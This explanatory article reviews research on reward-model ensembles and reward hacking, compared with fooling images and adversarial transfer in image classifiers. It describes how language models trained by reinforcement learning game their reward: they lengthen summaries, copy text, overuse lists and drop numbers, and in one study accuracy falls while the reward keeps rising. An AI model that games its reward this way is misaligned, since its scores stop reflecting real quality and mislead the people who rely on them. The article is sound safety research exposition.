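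The AlexNet results also suggest that it matters how much of the network is retrained. In 2015, training the whole network on CPPN images cut median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. In 2025, retraining only the last layer cut it from 90.81% to 83.97%, with a similar number of fooling images and the same number of queries. If the frozen features are similar for a CPPN pattern and a starfish, a new final layer may not separate them well. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including how the researchers chose the training images.

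### How reward models combine their scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Engineers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. If the responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the model's probability that people prefer b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(a) − r(b))).

Developers then use the scores to get better responses from a language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself so that its responses score higher. With either method, the score may rise without the responses improving, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

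Here the reward model corresponds to the source network, and an evaluator not used in the optimisation corresponds to the unseen network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard measure of overoptimisation as the gap between the optimised model's score and that of a held-out reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model must be reliable on the outputs that optimisation produces, as well as accurate on ordinary comparisons.

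An ensemble of reward models needs a rule for combining scores. Researchers use the mean, the median, the minimum (a worst-case rule), and penalties for disagreement, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. The table applies these rules to three invented responses.

| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
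| 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the first response is bad but only the fifth model gives it a low score, the minimum and the penalised mean correctly rank it below the decent second response. If the third response is equally bad but all five models give it high scores, every rule ranks it first.

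The minimum and the median also need comparable scores. The training formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so a model could add 10 to every score for a prompt without losing accuracy. The minimum would then come from whichever member had the lowest offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with a small penalty that pulls the scores of each training pair towards zero.

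### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Engineers usually make a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large amount of text and then fine-tuning it on human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to know which of these stages makes ensemble members differ in useful ways. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

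The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. The selecting model scored these responses highest, models with the same pretraining seed scored them lower, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them lower still. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

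The researchers next built ensembles of five. A pretrain ensemble had five different pretraining seeds. A fine-tune ensemble shared one pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. With the mean as the rule and the largest models, a bigger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the language model's ordinary ones at these rates:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
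| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

Members of a fine-tune ensemble start from identical weights, so they begin with the same internal representation of text. The preference data then shape how they score familiar responses, but their scores for unusual responses depend more on what they learned in pretraining, which is the same for all five members.

The linear model can include this if we split the private part in two. Let each scorer have three components of equal length, one shared by all scorers, one from its pretraining and one from its fine-tuning. An output optimised on one scorer keeps 1/3 of its gain on a scorer with different pretraining. With a fine-tune ensemble of five, averaging shrinks only the fine-tuning component, and the output keeps 1/(1 + 1 + 0.2), or 45%. With a pretrain ensemble of the same size, averaging shrinks both the pretraining and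 fine-tuning components, and the output keeps 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 71%. Adding members to the fine-tune ensemble can't raise its figure above 50%.

When a separate language model, PaLM 2, judged the results, pretrain ensembles were significantly better at selecting summaries, but the ensembles didn't differ significantly in selecting helpful dialogue responses. All ensembles brought only small gains for summaries optimised to be factually consistent with their source.

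Evaluation with PaLM 2 also showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than evaluation with the larger reward model did. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, whereas PaLM 2 wasn't. An evaluator that the search never used can therefore still share enough of the source's errors to make the results look too good.

### Errors that every member shared

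Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which reinforcement learning exploited the pretrain ensembles, and in each case all the members gave the change a higher reward. In helpful dialogue, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied twice as much from the original text. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

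Part of this can be traced to the data, in which people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Optimisation greatly amplified that preference. This resembles the shared-feature account of fooling images, in which several networks learn the same imperfect cue from the same examples. The lists are harder to explain this way, since they were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction once responses move far from the training data.

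Using models from different families doesn't necessarily remove shared errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model to solve mathematical word problems and rewarded it with the average judgement of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first but declined with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The reward averaged log-probabilities, so a single very low probability reduced it more than it would reduce an ordinary mean. If three models give 99% and one gives 1%, the ordinary mean is 75%, but averaging the logarithms corresponds to 31%. However, one of the four judges was the language model being trained, so the ensemble wasn't entirely independent of it.

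### What agreement can and can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error in their mean score has the variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The first term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the second approaches ρσ². The ensemble is therefore equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In tests with four reward models, this number was about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

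That estimate may be too pessimistic. Calculating the errors requires the true quality of each response, but Afrin and Shihab used a held-out judge's score instead. They prove that any noise in the held-out judge looks exactly like an error that all the members share. For example, if four judges and the held-out judge all make independent errors of equal size, the four judges' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5, which makes the four seem equivalent to 1.6 independent judges instead of four.

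The judges' scores alone can't correct an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a response 3, it could be worth 3, or it could be worth 0 and have fooled them all into giving it 3. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges. To detect a shared error, we need outside evidence, such as a correct answer that a program can check.

Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 solutions that a small language model wrote for each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. Selecting the solution with the highest mean score found a correct one for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge, although the model had produced at least one correct solution for about 37%. Neither using the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement did reliably better than the mean.

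Unseen evaluators can also disagree. Rankings by two held-out judges from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Whether an optimised response appears to transfer can therefore depend on which judge is used.

### Does a shared pretrained base raise transfer?

Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more about the selected responses than those that didn't, though both groups had the same design, size and preference data. This suggests that sharing a seed increased their agreement.

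Consistent with this, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of ensembles that save computing power by attaching several final layers to one shared base. Members with a slightly adapted base resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the final layer, presumably because members with an identical base inherit more of the same errors.

The evidence for image classifiers is weaker. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of publicly available pretrained bases, or backbones. They altered photographs using one classifier and tested them on another with the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings. They also altered photographs using the backbone alone, and these were often nearly as effective as ones made with full access to the target.

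This shows that a public backbone can help an attacker, but not how much of the transfer comes from sharing it, because every pair shared a backbone. The comparison with attacks that use no knowledge of the target doesn't measure this either. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed those attacks only 10 queries per image, and they say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

One of their results does suggest that the backbone plays a role. Transfer was much weaker when training had adjusted all of the target's weights than when it had adjusted only the final layers. We would expect this if transfer depends on weights the two classifiers still share. But fully trained classifiers might also be harder to fool with altered photographs from any source, which only a test with unrelated backbones could rule out.

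### Limits of the comparison with evolved images

A search for inputs that score highly on a reward model or an image classifier can exploit errors that only that model makes. An ensemble averages out some of these errors, but not errors that its members share. The same reasoning applies to any learned evaluator, and experiments on both reward models and image classifiers support it.

Transfer means something different for reward models, though. A fooling image shows no object, so a confident label from an unseen network is always a mistake, whereas a response that also scores well with an unseen evaluator may just be better. The 90% win rate for pretrain ensembles probably reflects real improvement as well as some shared errors, and separating the two requires human judgement or checkable answers.

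Optimised responses also stay closer to normal data than fooling images do, because they come from a language model that already writes fluently, and reinforcement learning usually penalises moving too far from that model's original behaviour. They are more like faces from an image generator than evolved static. A study could roughly mirror the comparison between the two encodings by comparing these responses with strings produced by a search that changes each word independently, using examples that score equally well on the source reward model. None of these studies did this, so they provide no evidence on whether CPPN images transfer better than pixel noise.
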